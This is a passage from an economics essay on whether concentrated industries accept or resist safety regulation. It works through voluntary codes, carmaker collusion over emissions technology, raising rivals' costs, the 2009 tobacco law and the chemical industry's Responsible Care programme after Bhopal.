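The finding weakens the case for small numbers only somewhat, because in a real market a new competitor usually does change the incentives. In the safety agreement above, going from two firms to five raises the one-year gain from cheating from 49 to 142 percent of what an honest firm earns. Students choosing outputs for an average payment of about 14 euros are also a rough stand-in for executives who have known one another for years. Still, the finding suggests that a larger industry could also keep an agreement if something else reduced the temptation to cheat, such as inspectors who catch cheats quickly.

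### A code in place of a law

Firms that can agree may agree to make their products or factories safer. *Self-Regulation of Pollution* (Garvie, 1997) gives a reason for them to do so even without a threat of legislation. In its Cournot model, customers buy less when they know the industry pollutes more, so a firm that cleans up raises the price it can charge. A firm too small to affect the price has no such incentive. Even a large firm does too little on its own because its rivals share the benefit.

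A trade association can solve this by setting the level of pollution control that maximises the whole industry's profits. Garvie finds that industry-wide codes lead to more pollution control than codes each company chooses for itself, and that voluntary codes work best in highly concentrated industries whose pollutants accumulate. The argument depends on customers knowing about the harm and caring enough to buy less, so it is weak when the pollution harms people near the factory but most customers live far away.

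Even without pressure from customers, firms can have a reason to adopt voluntary measures if doing so keeps lawmakers from imposing stricter ones. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) explain when this works. In their model, firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, which takes money and effort. If they organise, they and the firms both lobby, and the government sets a standard. Finally, the firms compete in a Cournot market.

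Because consumers must pay to organise and lobby for a law, the firms can prevent it by offering a weaker voluntary code. Suppose the law would bring consumers benefits worth 100, and organising and lobbying for it would cost them 30. A code worth 70 to them is then enough to persuade them not to lobby. The firms also save what they would have spent on fighting the law.

In Maxwell and colleagues' model, an industry may do nothing voluntarily when its critics are very weak or very well organised. If a campaign would cost the public more than 100, nobody will start one, so the firms have no reason to offer anything. If a campaign costs only 5, the code has to be worth 95, and the firms may find that too expensive and prefer to risk legislation.

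Firms can prevent a law in more cases if they collude. A firm acting separately will make a small cut in its pollution if it knows that the public will otherwise campaign for a law. It won't make a large cut, because it can rely on its rivals to cut theirs. Their voluntary cuts reduce the further cuts that a law would require, so the firm gets a milder law without spending anything. Firms that can coordinate avoid this problem and can make cuts large enough to satisfy a better organised public. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that antitrust authorities should let industries coordinate on voluntary pollution control.

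Maxwell and colleagues find it ambiguous whether industries with fewer firms forestall more laws. Having more firms makes free-riding worse, but it also changes how hard each side would lobby and what standard would result, so the code needed to prevent a campaign could become either stricter or weaker. The paper cites Arora and Cason (1995), who studied a voluntary American programme to reduce toxic emissions and found that firms from less concentrated industries were more likely to take part. This is some of the most direct evidence on the question, and it goes against the simple view that fewer firms cooperate more easily.

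There is better evidence that a threat of regulation encourages voluntary action. According to Maxwell and colleagues, American factories cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, although no law limited those releases. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases per dollar of industrial output. The researchers used membership to measure how easily the public could organise, and allowed for the possibility that pollution itself affects membership.

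But these reductions were not entirely voluntary, because a 1986 law had forced companies to publish their releases. On the day the first figures came out, the companies that reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value. Embarrassment in front of investors could explain some of the cuts, even if managers never expected another law. Also, no figures from before 1987 exist to show whether releases were already falling.

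Maxwell and colleagues argue that when firms forestall a law with voluntary measures, the public is usually better off than if it had fought for the law, because it saves the cost of the campaign. They assume that the measures are binding, for instance because a company has built them into its factory. A code that members can abandon once the bill has failed gives the public much less. Critics of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, similarly feared that companies would use it as an excuse to refuse stricter practices.

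Easy agreement may lead a small group of firms to behave more safely than a large one, but it may also make the group more successful at preventing a safety mandate. If outsiders undercut the group's safety code, its members may change their minds and ask for a mandate, as the American makers of all-terrain vehicles did.

### Do concentrated industries lobby together?

Bombardini and Trebbi (2011), in *Competition and Political Organization*, found that firms in concentrated industries did more of their lobbying alone, and less through trade associations, than firms in competitive industries. They used American lobbying reports on trade policy from 1999 to 2001 to calculate how much of each industry's spending came from individual firms. If fewer firms cooperate more easily, one would expect the opposite result.

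In roughly 15 to 20 percent of the industries, the association did more than nine tenths of the lobbying, and in 40 to 55 percent, individual firms did that much. Firms whose products had few close substitutes were also more likely to lobby alone.

Bombardini and Trebbi explain this by comparing two tariffs. A firm can lobby for a tariff on imports that compete with its own product, or join its rivals in lobbying for one that covers the whole industry. The narrow tariff lets the firm charge more, but customers will switch if they see its rivals' products as close substitutes. In that case the firm gains more if everyone's prices rise together, so it joins its rivals despite the temptation to let them pay for the lobbying.

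In a model by Pecorino (2001), a larger industry may find it easier to cooperate. More firms make the outcome without cooperation worse, so each firm has more to lose by breaking an agreement. The standard calculation of how patient firms must be to sustain a price agreement does not capture this effect, because it assumes that profits fall to zero after a breakdown regardless of how many firms there are.

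A firm that lobbies by itself has not necessarily failed to cooperate with others. A company with 40 percent of a market may not need anyone else's money, as in Olson's example. It may also want clauses that suit only itself. The tariff results may not carry over completely, because tariffs can apply to a narrow group of products, whereas a safety mandate often covers a whole industry. But mandates have exemptions, deadlines and size limits, and a large firm can lobby for those separately. So in a concentrated industry, the lack of a joint position is weak evidence that the firms disagree about the mandate itself.

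### Agreements to hold safety back

Competition sometimes pushes firms to adopt a safety measure that they would all prefer to avoid. Suppose that two firms in the Cournot market each earn 400, and that either can spend 150 to develop a cleaner engine that buyers value at 6 more per car. If only one firm develops it, that firm earns 426 and its rival earns 324. If both do, each earns 334. Each firm therefore earns more by developing the engine, whatever the other does, but both would earn 66 more if they agreed not to develop it.

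Such an agreement can also keep regulators from learning what is possible. If one company sold a cleaner car, the others would struggle to convince lawmakers that nobody can build one.

In January 1969, the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of making this kind of agreement. Its civil antitrust suit named General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association as defendants, and seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*. The government had encouraged the companies to work together on devices to reduce smog, but the department alleged that they had used this cooperation to delay the devices, starting as early as 1953.

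According to the court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, the complaint accused the automakers of eliminating competition in researching, making and installing pollution-control equipment, and in buying patents for it. A central part of the case was a 1955 agreement that let the companies use one another's patents. Sharing patents can spread a good invention quickly, but it can also remove much of the reason to invent one, since the company that pays for the research gets no lead over its rivals.

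The evidence never went through a full trial. After eight months of negotiation, the two sides proposed a settlement in September 1969, and the final judgment followed on 29 October. The companies admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. The settlement prohibited them from sharing confidential information about emissions technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981).

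Private lawsuits followed, but they did not establish how long any delay had lasted. In a later ruling on those suits, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the court noted that the plaintiffs had conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue. The government's case shows what the government believed and what the companies promised to stop doing, but it is weaker evidence that a conspiracy actually delayed cleaner cars.

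The European case is much stronger because the companies admitted their part. On 8 July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (including Audi and Porsche) had colluded over technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. The technology, selective catalytic reduction, injects a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. The companies agreed on AdBlue tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills, and reached a common understanding of a car's average fluid use. A smaller tank leaves less fluid for cleaning unless drivers refill it more often.

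The collusion lasted from 25 June 2009 to 1 October 2014, according to a letter in the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021). Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains that the companies had met in technical groups known as the "circles of five". The five brands belonged to only three independent companies. The Commission concluded that the companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required and had avoided competing to do so.

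Daimler, which had revealed the cartel, was not fined. The others paid €875,189,000 in total, and all acknowledged their involvement, according to IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021), which reprints the Commission's announcement. Volkswagen paid about €502 million of this and BMW about €373 million, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. The Commission had never before fined companies solely for colluding to restrict technical development, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021).

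The Commission did not object to some of the carmakers' cooperation, including standardising the filler neck for AdBlue, discussing its quality and developing dosing software, as Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) explains. It initially suspected collusion over particle filters for petrol cars, but did not find enough evidence. It also found no sign that the companies had coordinated the illegal software used to cheat emissions tests. Frontier developers that want to cooperate on safety face a similar legal distinction between sharing useful technical work and agreeing to hold it back.

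In the European case, the companies could accept an existing legal minimum while agreeing not to compete to exceed it. Willingness to accept a mandate is therefore a poor guide to how much safety a small group of firms will provide, particularly if the legal standard is low.

Neither case can show that having few firms caused the collusion. Investigators find only some agreements, and both groups of carmakers had other advantages, including regular technical meetings and, in the American case, official encouragement. The American suit also named eleven manufacturers, though a few large ones dominated the market. The German agreement lasted more than five years even though other carmakers sold diesels in Europe throughout that time. Buyers may not have cared enough about cleaner exhaust for an outsider to win much business by offering it.

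Still, regulators are more likely to find a company willing to depart from the industry's position when there are more firms. If each firm independently had a 20 percent chance of revealing that a safer design was feasible, the chance that at least one would do so would be 49 percent with three firms and 89 percent with ten. Real firms share suppliers, engineers and trade associations, so their choices are not independent, and adding competitors would probably help less than this.

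## Who gains from a rule that rivals find harder to meet?

A firm that supports a safety rule its rivals oppose may expect to meet it more cheaply than they can. In the earlier Cournot example, a mandate cost every firm 19 percent of its profit because all had the same compliance costs. If those costs differ, the same mandate can leave one firm better off than it would be with no rule.

A firm can gain from a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself, which economists call raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compare this with the older tactic of cutting prices until competitors go bankrupt. Price cuts lose money immediately, and a large firm loses it faster than its smaller victims. But a competitor whose costs go up soon produces less, which raises the market price, so the firm that raised those costs gains straight away, even if nobody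 leaves the market. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the firm that wants it almost nothing.

### How large an advantage does a firm need?

Suppose a rule raises one firm's unit cost by a and the unit cost of each of its rivals by b. In the Cournot market, the price rises by the sum of all the cost increases divided by N + 1. The favoured firm gains if the price rises by more than its own cost:

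(a + (N − 1)b) / (N + 1) > a

This simplifies to

a < b × (N − 1)/N

With two firms, the favoured firm gains only if its cost rises by less than half as much as its rival's. With five, the limit is four fifths of each rival's increase. The table shows what happens if the rule costs one firm 4 per unit and each of the others 6.

| Number of firms | Favoured firm gains if its cost rises by less than | Change in favoured firm's profit | Change in each rival's profit |
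|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 of rivals' increase | −7% | −25% |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0 | −25% |
| 5 | 4/5 | +14% | −25% |
| 10 | 9/10 | +52% | −25% |

The favoured firm pays for the safety measure in every row, so a rule's cost to a company is poor evidence that the company supports the rule unselfishly.

More rivals make it easier for a favoured firm to gain, but they also mean more opponents. In the market of ten, nine firms oppose the rule. If several firms share the cost advantage, how large it must be depends only on how many firms lack it. With five firms, four of which find the rule cheaper, each of the four gains only if its cost rises by less than half as much as the fifth firm's, so a broad coalition needs a much larger advantage than a single supporter does. Unequal costs are therefore better at explaining why an industry splits over a mandate than why all of it accepts one.

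Salop and Scheffman use a different market, in which one dominant firm faces a fringe of small firms that take the price as given. Raising the fringe's costs helps the dominant firm most when customers have no good alternative and so keep buying as the price rises. Suppose the fringe has half the market and produces 1 percent more when the price rises by 1 percent. If customers buy 0.5 percent less in response to the same rise, the price goes up by half of the fringe's extra cost, and the dominant firm gains as long as its own cost rises by less than the price does. If customers buy 2 percent less, the price goes up by only a fifth of the fringe's extra cost.

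### Driving rivals out

A fixed cost doesn't change how much a firm sells if it stays in the market, so in the Cournot model a firm can gain from such a cost only if the cost drives some rivals out. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that economists had mostly studied variable costs, but fixed costs are often more realistic for rules that require tests and paperwork.

Suppose a new rule requires an annual audit in the market of five firms that earn 100 each. The audit costs three of the firms 30 each, because they already keep the necessary records, and costs the other two 150 each. If one of those two leaves, the four remaining firms earn 144 each before paying for the audit. That is still less than the other firm's audit cost, so it leaves too. The remaining three then earn 225 − 30 = 195 each, almost twice what they earned without the rule.

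An audit that cost every firm 30 would drive none out and leave each earning 70. If it cost each firm 150, two would leave and the other three would earn 75 each, less than before the audit. At 250, only two firms would remain, and they would benefit, earning 150 each. But identical firms can't know in advance which of them will survive, so each would have a two in five chance of staying and expected earnings of only 60. The gain in the first example depends on the three firms knowing that the rule will hurt other firms more.

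In the first example, the rule reduces the number of competitors. Before the rule, three of the five firms want it and two oppose it. Afterwards, three firms remain, and all of them support it. Someone who looked only at the later market might wrongly conclude that having few competitors made the industry willing to accept regulation.

Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes two of the economist Sam Peltzman's examples of rules that are harder for small firms to meet. Drug companies must prove to the FDA that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank law of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, also brought high administrative costs, and many smaller banks left the market.

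### Why would an industry want regulation?

Peltzman was reconsidering an argument Stigler made in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler held that an industry usually acquires its regulation, and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He listed four things an industry might want from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and price-fixing. Control over entry is often worth more than cash, because without it new firms can enter and claim a share of a subsidy. Stigler pointed out that the agency regulating American airlines had not let any new trunk line start since 1938.

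Critics have accused AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. The idea is now closely associated with Stigler's article, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in it. Stigler also allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, that clearly hurt the industry.

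Most of Stigler's examples are licences, quotas and controlled prices. His closest example to a safety mandate is the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. Heavy trucks damage roads, but they also took business from railways, especially on short journeys. The need to protect roads does not easily explain why Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

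Stigler then compared limits across the states. They were stricter where railway journeys were shorter and trucks competed more directly with trains, and looser where farmers owned more trucks. They were also looser where more of the roads had a high-quality surface, as one would expect if lawmakers cared about road damage. The interests of railways and farmers and the condition of the roads all seem to have affected the limits.

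Large firms don't always get the rules that suit them, either. Stigler argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. In 1959, for example, the US government let the smallest oil refineries import 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day, while the largest could import only 3.8 percent. Exempting small firms from a safety mandate favours them in a similar way, and can turn a large firm's expected gain from the mandate into a loss.

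### Does the safest firm want a minimum standard?

In several models of minimum quality standards, a company that already exceeds the proposed standard is worse off under it, even though only its rivals would have to change.

Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, considers firms that first choose their quality and then compete on price. Better quality has a higher fixed cost. With two firms, one sells a better product than the other, and this difference weakens price competition between them. A minimum standard makes the worse product better and therefore a closer substitute, so price competition becomes fiercer. The high-quality firm improves its own product to regain some of the difference, but it ends up with higher costs and less profit. The low-quality firm gains because the standard commits it to a better product, which its customers pay for. The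 low-quality firm also gains in Crampes and Hollander (1995), which studies two firms whose quality affects the cost of each unit rather than the fixed cost.

Figures in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition* (Pezzino, 2006) imply that a standard that raises the lower quality by 1 percent lowers the high-quality firm's profit by about 0.3 percent. It raises the low-quality firm's profit by less than 0.01 percent, so that firm has a reason to accept the standard but hardly any reason to campaign for one.

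Adding a third firm removes even that supporter. Scarpa (1998) found that when three firms compete on price, a standard reduces the profits of all three. The middle firm improves its product to stay ahead of the cheapest, which brings it closer to the best. High quality then becomes less profitable for the top firm, which lowers its own quality, so average quality falls even though the worst product has improved. Pezzino compares this with the results when firms compete on quantity.

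| Market | High-quality firm's profit | Middle firm's profit | Low-quality firm's profit | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, price competition | Falls | – | Rises slightly | Rises |
| Two firms, quantity competition | Falls | – | Falls | Rises |
| Three firms, price competition | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Three firms, quantity competition | Falls | Falls | Falls | Rises |

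The table covers only mild standards that every firm can meet and stay in business. In Pezzino's market of three firms that compete on quantity, a standard a little more than twice the lowest firm's quality would drive that firm out. Based on a comparison of his figures for two and three firms, the high-quality firm would then earn about 5 percent more than before any standard, and the middle firm about 50 percent more. So the two higher-quality firms would oppose a mild standard but support one strict enough to drive out the third. Lambertini and Scarpa (1999), in *Minimum Quality Standards and Predatory Behaviour*, also find that a standard can make predatory behaviour possible by changing which firms remain in the market.

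These models assume that buyers notice quality and will pay for it. A standard that protects only outsiders, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant, wouldn't make the firms' products closer substitutes. Its effect would depend mainly on which firms could comply most cheaply.

### Inventing a way to comply

A firm can also create its own cost advantage and then ask for a stricter rule. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) models this as a sequence in which a regulator announces a standard, firms invest in cheaper ways to meet it, the regulator revises the standard based on what they achieved, and the firms then compete.

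A monopolist has good reason not to invest in research, because any success would lead the regulator to demand more. In Puller's example, the monopolist does no research, and the regulator settles for a 77 percent cut in the harm from each unit. If the regulator could commit to its original standard, the monopolist would do some research and the cut would be 90 percent.

With two firms, the lack of a commitment barely changes the cut, which is 97 percent instead of 98. A firm that holds back its research risks a rival inventing something that prompts a stricter standard, which only the rival can meet cheaply. The carmakers' agreements on emissions technology would have protected them against this risk.

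The effect weakens if rivals can copy an invention. In the same example, once four fifths of a firm's progress spreads to its competitor, neither firm does any research. Puller solves the model only for one and two firms, so the results don't show whether five would invest more than two.

Puller's examples include Whirlpool, which developed more efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher energy standards. An executive at its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool thought it could use regulation "to their competitive advantage". Chrysler favoured a stricter fuel-economy standard in the 1980s, after dropping many of its large cars, while General Motors and Ford generally opposed it. Puller also cites DuPont, which had a lead in substitutes for CFCs.

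In 1991, the oil company Unocal showed California's air regulator how to make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply, without mentioning its pending patents. The regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with them, and courts later let Unocal collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed its patent. Unocal gained from a rule whose requirements it had helped to choose, though the rule also made petrol cleaner.

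### The cigarette makers

The American tobacco law of 2009 fits the idea of raising rivals' costs unusually well. Philip Morris outsold all its competitors combined in the last quarter of 2008, according to the Washington Examiner opinion column *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat 'tobacco industry'*. The company sold more packs of Marlboro that year than Reynolds and Lorillard sold of all their brands combined. Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* reported that when President Obama signed the law in June 2009, Philip Morris strongly supported it, while its competitors complained that it would strengthen the market leader.

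Two parts of the law explain the complaint. The first restricts advertising. Smokers already know Marlboro, but a smaller brand needs advertising to win them over, so the same restriction hurts it more. The second gives the FDA power over new products, which makes it harder for any firm to attract smokers with something new. A market leader loses little if market shares stay the same. An analyst quoted in NBC News' *Cigarette makers split as tobacco wars resume* said Reynolds opposed the law because the company did not want to "be stuck at 10 percent market share with Camel".

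Reynolds called one version of the bill the "most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades", according to Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*. In the same article, a lawyer for Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, said that supporting the bill would strengthen Philip Morris's reputation as the most responsible manufacturer. Philip Morris also complained of unfair competition from counterfeit and contraband cigarettes, according to Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Affirms Support of FDA Measures*. Analysts told NBC News that the company was protecting its market share but also wanted to reduce its legal risks and make regulation more predictable.

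Market leadership is a much better explanation for the disagreement between Philip Morris and Reynolds than for Philip Morris's change of mind. Philip Morris was already the largest cigarette maker when it fought the FDA alongside its rivals, and it kept seeking regulation after the companies won in the Supreme Court in 2000, as Barker recounts. Something else must have changed, and legal risk and reputation are plausible candidates.

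A decade after the law passed, Philip Morris still sold about half of American cigarettes. This is consistent with the law having protected its market share, but the company could also have kept that share without the law. The market changed in other ways too, particularly when Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015. The stances companies took on the law before it passed are therefore better evidence for the theory than their later sales, because they at least show who expected to gain.

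### Do favoured firms really profit?

In *Predation through Regulation*, a 1985 working paper that became a journal article in 1987, Bartel and Thomas looked for such gains across American manufacturing industries between 1974 and 1978. They measured the burden of workplace safety rules by fines from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and the burden of environmental rules by what each industry spent on reducing pollution. They tested whether these burdens hurt profits and wages less in industries with larger plants, more unionised workers, or more workers in the Northeast and Midwest.

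The rules could be expected to favour large plants, which could spread compliance costs over more output, and unionised plants, which were often safer before the rules took effect. Plants in the South and West were likely to be at a disadvantage because they faced stricter environmental requirements. This was partly because new plants and places with clean air had to meet tighter standards.

Regulation reduced profits in an industry with average plant size, unionisation and share of workers in the Northeast and Midwest. With the other two characteristics at their averages, the estimated effect became positive once more than about 54 percent of an industry's workers were unionised (the average was 44 percent), or more than about 58 percent worked in the Northeast and Midwest (the average was 43 percent). Plant size mattered little. Its benefit disappeared above about 200 workers, and industries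 with the largest plants did slightly worse than average. The wage results supported the theory more, since regulation was associated with higher pay in industries with large, unionised or northern plants. Bartel and Thomas suggest that workers may have taken most of the gains.

Bartel and Thomas conclude that large, unionised northern firms were "clearly gaining wealth" at the expense of small, non-union southern ones. Their profit results give little support to the claim about size, and they concede that their profit data were poor. The data on fines came from only 22 states. The study also compares whole industries, so it can't show one firm profiting at a rival's expense, and it doesn't examine whether the apparent winners had lobbied for the rules.

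Studies of a single rule can show more about its effects on individual firms. Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, argue that existing firms can benefit from a rule that keeps newcomers out or raises some firms' costs more than others'. They used share prices to study OSHA's limits on cotton dust, which causes lung disease in textile workers. If a company's share price rises when a rule becomes more likely, investors presumably expect the company to gain from it. They found an advantage for larger cotton firms.

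*The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards* (Hughes, Magat and Ricks, 1986) examined share prices around the main events in the standard's development and found no advantage for larger firms. No single event had a clear effect, but the paper's best estimate was that cotton firms lost about 23 percent of their market value over all the events combined. The industry also behaved as if it expected to lose. According to Public Citizen's *Five Rules That Save Workers' Lives*, its trade association played down the disease and sued OSHA in 1981. Some member firms may still have gained, but the evidence is much weaker than in the tobacco case.

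### Can a self-interested rule still be a good one?

Even if a firm supports a rule only to hurt its rivals, the rule may be worth having. In the earlier audit example, two firms leave, which raises the price from 50 to 55. Customers lose 237.5 from paying more and buying less, while total profits rise from 500 to 585. Society is therefore 152.5 worse off before counting any safety benefits. If the audits prevent accidents that would have cost 300, the rule is worthwhile, even though three firms supported it for their own profit. Those firms would support it just as strongly if the audits prevented almost no accidents.

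The firms' motives are therefore little evidence of whether the rule is good for the public, which depends on how much harm it prevents. Bartel and Thomas call the rules they study predatory, but note that proving overall harm to consumers would require comparing all the costs and benefits to society, which they did not attempt. *Cotton dust regulation* (Viscusi, 1984) found that the cotton dust standard improved workers' health and cost much less than expected, but that the cost was still far above estimates of what the improvement was worth.

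The firms' motives matter more when lawmakers choose between versions of a rule. Suppose the government offered to pay for the two weaker firms' audits, so that all five could meet the same standard. A company that supports the rule because it fears being undercut by careless rivals should have little objection, since those rivals would have to become safer. A company that hopes the rule will drive the weaker firms out would object, because it would earn 70 instead of 195 with all five firms in the market.

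## What did chemical makers do after Bhopal?

On 3 December 1984, a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas. It killed at least 3,000 people, and by some estimates 20,000. Union Carbide's American chairman said soon afterwards, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." He had an obvious interest in saying so, but other chemical companies came to agree. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes an insurance broker who said Bhopal had given underwriters "an excuse to say no" to businesses that handled chemicals, even harmless ones. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000).

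Firms have a shared reputation when the public and regulators blame a whole industry for one firm's accident. A few years before Bhopal, Dow's Canadian company found that people who lived within six kilometres of its plants had opinions about Dow itself, but people farther away judged Dow by their opinion of the chemical industry (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004, *Responsible Care*). Governments can also treat firms as a group. When American officials could not tell which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, they charged all chemical producers a fee for the clean-up.

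When firms share a reputation, a careful firm has a reason to want rules for its competitors, and that reason gets stronger as their number grows. Suppose each firm has a 2 percent chance every year of an accident bad enough to hurt them all. The chance that at least one of a firm's competitors has such an accident in a given year is about 8 percent in an industry of five firms and about 97 percent in an industry of 180. A firm can remove only its own 2 percent, so in the larger industry its precautions barely protect its reputation unless the others take them too. A voluntary agreement is also harder to keep in a large group. The American chemical makers wrote a code, although a large industry in this position might be expected to ask for a law.

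### A code without expulsions

The Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), the main American trade body, began a programme of community outreach and emergency planning in 1985. In October 1989 its members ratified a much broader code called Responsible Care, which the Canadian industry had developed first. Companies had to take part to stay in the association.

The programme has ten guiding principles and originally had six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes covered community relations and emergencies, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. They listed practices for companies to follow but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for an "ongoing reduction" in waste without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that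 a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the code, but it never expelled one for this. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It relied mostly on embarrassment. Executives of leading companies could press the laggards at regional meetings.

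The code also required companies to be open with the public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, tested this by calling 192 participating plants with nine questions about their policies. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the group repeated its test two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

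The association had about 180 members, which together made more than half of the industry's output by volume. Most chemical firms did not belong. King and Lenox's sample of about 1,500 firms included 130 participants in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The participants owned about a third of the plants, because they were much larger than the other firms.

Firms were more likely to join the programme if they were larger, specialised in chemicals, or had names that business students recognised. As in Olson's theory, a company like Dow or DuPont had so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that it could gain from the programme despite hundreds of free riders. But firms that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to join. They may have wanted help to improve, or a respectable membership they could cite when something went wrong.

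### Did one firm's accident hurt the others?

A company can lose value after a competitor's accident, even though it might gain some of the competitor's customers. Barnett and King cite a study of car recalls which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company making the recall. With so few large sellers in the market, General Motors should have been the obvious choice for worried buyers, so the damage to the industry's reputation must have outweighed the sales General Motors could expect to gain.

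To test for the same effect in chemicals, Barnett and King studied 735 firms with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. They searched newspapers for accidents at chemical plants and refineries, and kept 92 that had killed or injured someone and did not coincide with other important news about the company. They excluded Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they measured how much other firms' share prices moved over five days, compared with what the overall stock market would predict.

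An average accident, which injured three or four employees, cost the firm responsible about 1.4 percent of its market value. Other firms in the same part of the industry lost about 0.3 percent if the accident happened before Bhopal, 1.1 percent if it happened between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and almost nothing if it happened later.

The rise after Bhopal is less certain than it looks from these figures, because only about 4 percent of the observations come from before the disaster. The study has 30,751 observations, but they all come from 92 accidents, and one accident can move many share prices at once.

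The fall after 1989 could have other causes. Investors may have forgotten Bhopal, but Barnett and King found no sign of this when they allowed for the time since the disaster. New federal safety laws could also have reassured investors, but the fall was seen mainly after accidents at member companies, which the programme explains more easily than laws that applied to every company do.

Members were no better protected than non-members from accidents at other firms. A company outside the association therefore got the same benefit without paying dues or filling in assessments. Barnett and King do not know why the programme held together despite this. They mention reports that large companies pressured their suppliers, which is plausible in an industry that buys many of its own products, but there is little systematic evidence of it.

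The recovery in share prices also doesn't prove that the plants became safer. The programme included thousands of plant tours, an expensive advertising campaign and a better system for responding to emergencies. Barnett and King suggest that this openness may have calmed investors and neighbours whether or not the companies' performance improved. If so, a voluntary code can restore an industry's reputation without reducing the harm the industry causes.

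### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox measured releases of 246 chemicals from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighting them by toxicity. They compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business. Responsible Care members improved more slowly than other firms. After 1990, other firms began improving faster, while members continued at about their earlier pace. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted releases still fell by nearly half.

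These firms chose to join, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. A company with old, dirty plants might join because it needs help, then improve slowly because its plants are hard to clean up. The code would look harmful even if it had helped. To address this, King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. The difference between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant, but few firms changed status, so this test could easily have missed a real effect.

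Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, removed much of the problem of self-selection by comparing plants that became members because of conditions elsewhere with similar non-members. When a company joins, all its plants join. If political pressure in New Jersey makes Dow more willing to join, for example, its Louisiana plant becomes a member for reasons unrelated to conditions there. The method works only if a cleaner process at the New Jersey plant does not also make it cheaper to clean up the Louisiana plant.

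Their earlier estimates, for 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, showed either no average effect on pollution relative to plant size or, in some versions of the calculation, an increase of 7 to 9 percent. In their final estimates, for 3,278 plants, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year. The result depends on the method, so I would not put much weight on the exact figure. But none of these estimates shows that the code reduced pollution on average.

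King and Lenox suggest that joining may have made a plant dirtier because membership can work like insurance. A company that can point to an industry code after a complaint or an accident faces less pressure from outsiders, so it may put less effort into pollution control. This protection works only while outsiders cannot easily tell which members are following the code.

### Did members have fewer accidents?

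By contrast, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that Responsible Care cut the accident rate at member plants by 69 percent. They studied workplace accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, and counted 304 of these at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001.

Member plants had more accidents in the raw figures, so the estimate depends on a correction for self-selection. The table gives the chance that a plant had an accident in a given year. The second column covers accidents that involved breaches of safety rules related to the code or came from the chemical process itself.

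| Plants | All accidents | Accidents related to the code or the process |
|---|---|---|
| Non-members, observed | 1.12% | 0.74% |
| Members, observed | 1.59% | 1.19% |
| Members, estimated if they had not joined | 4.31% | 6.70% |
| Members, estimated with the programme | 1.32% | 0.95% |

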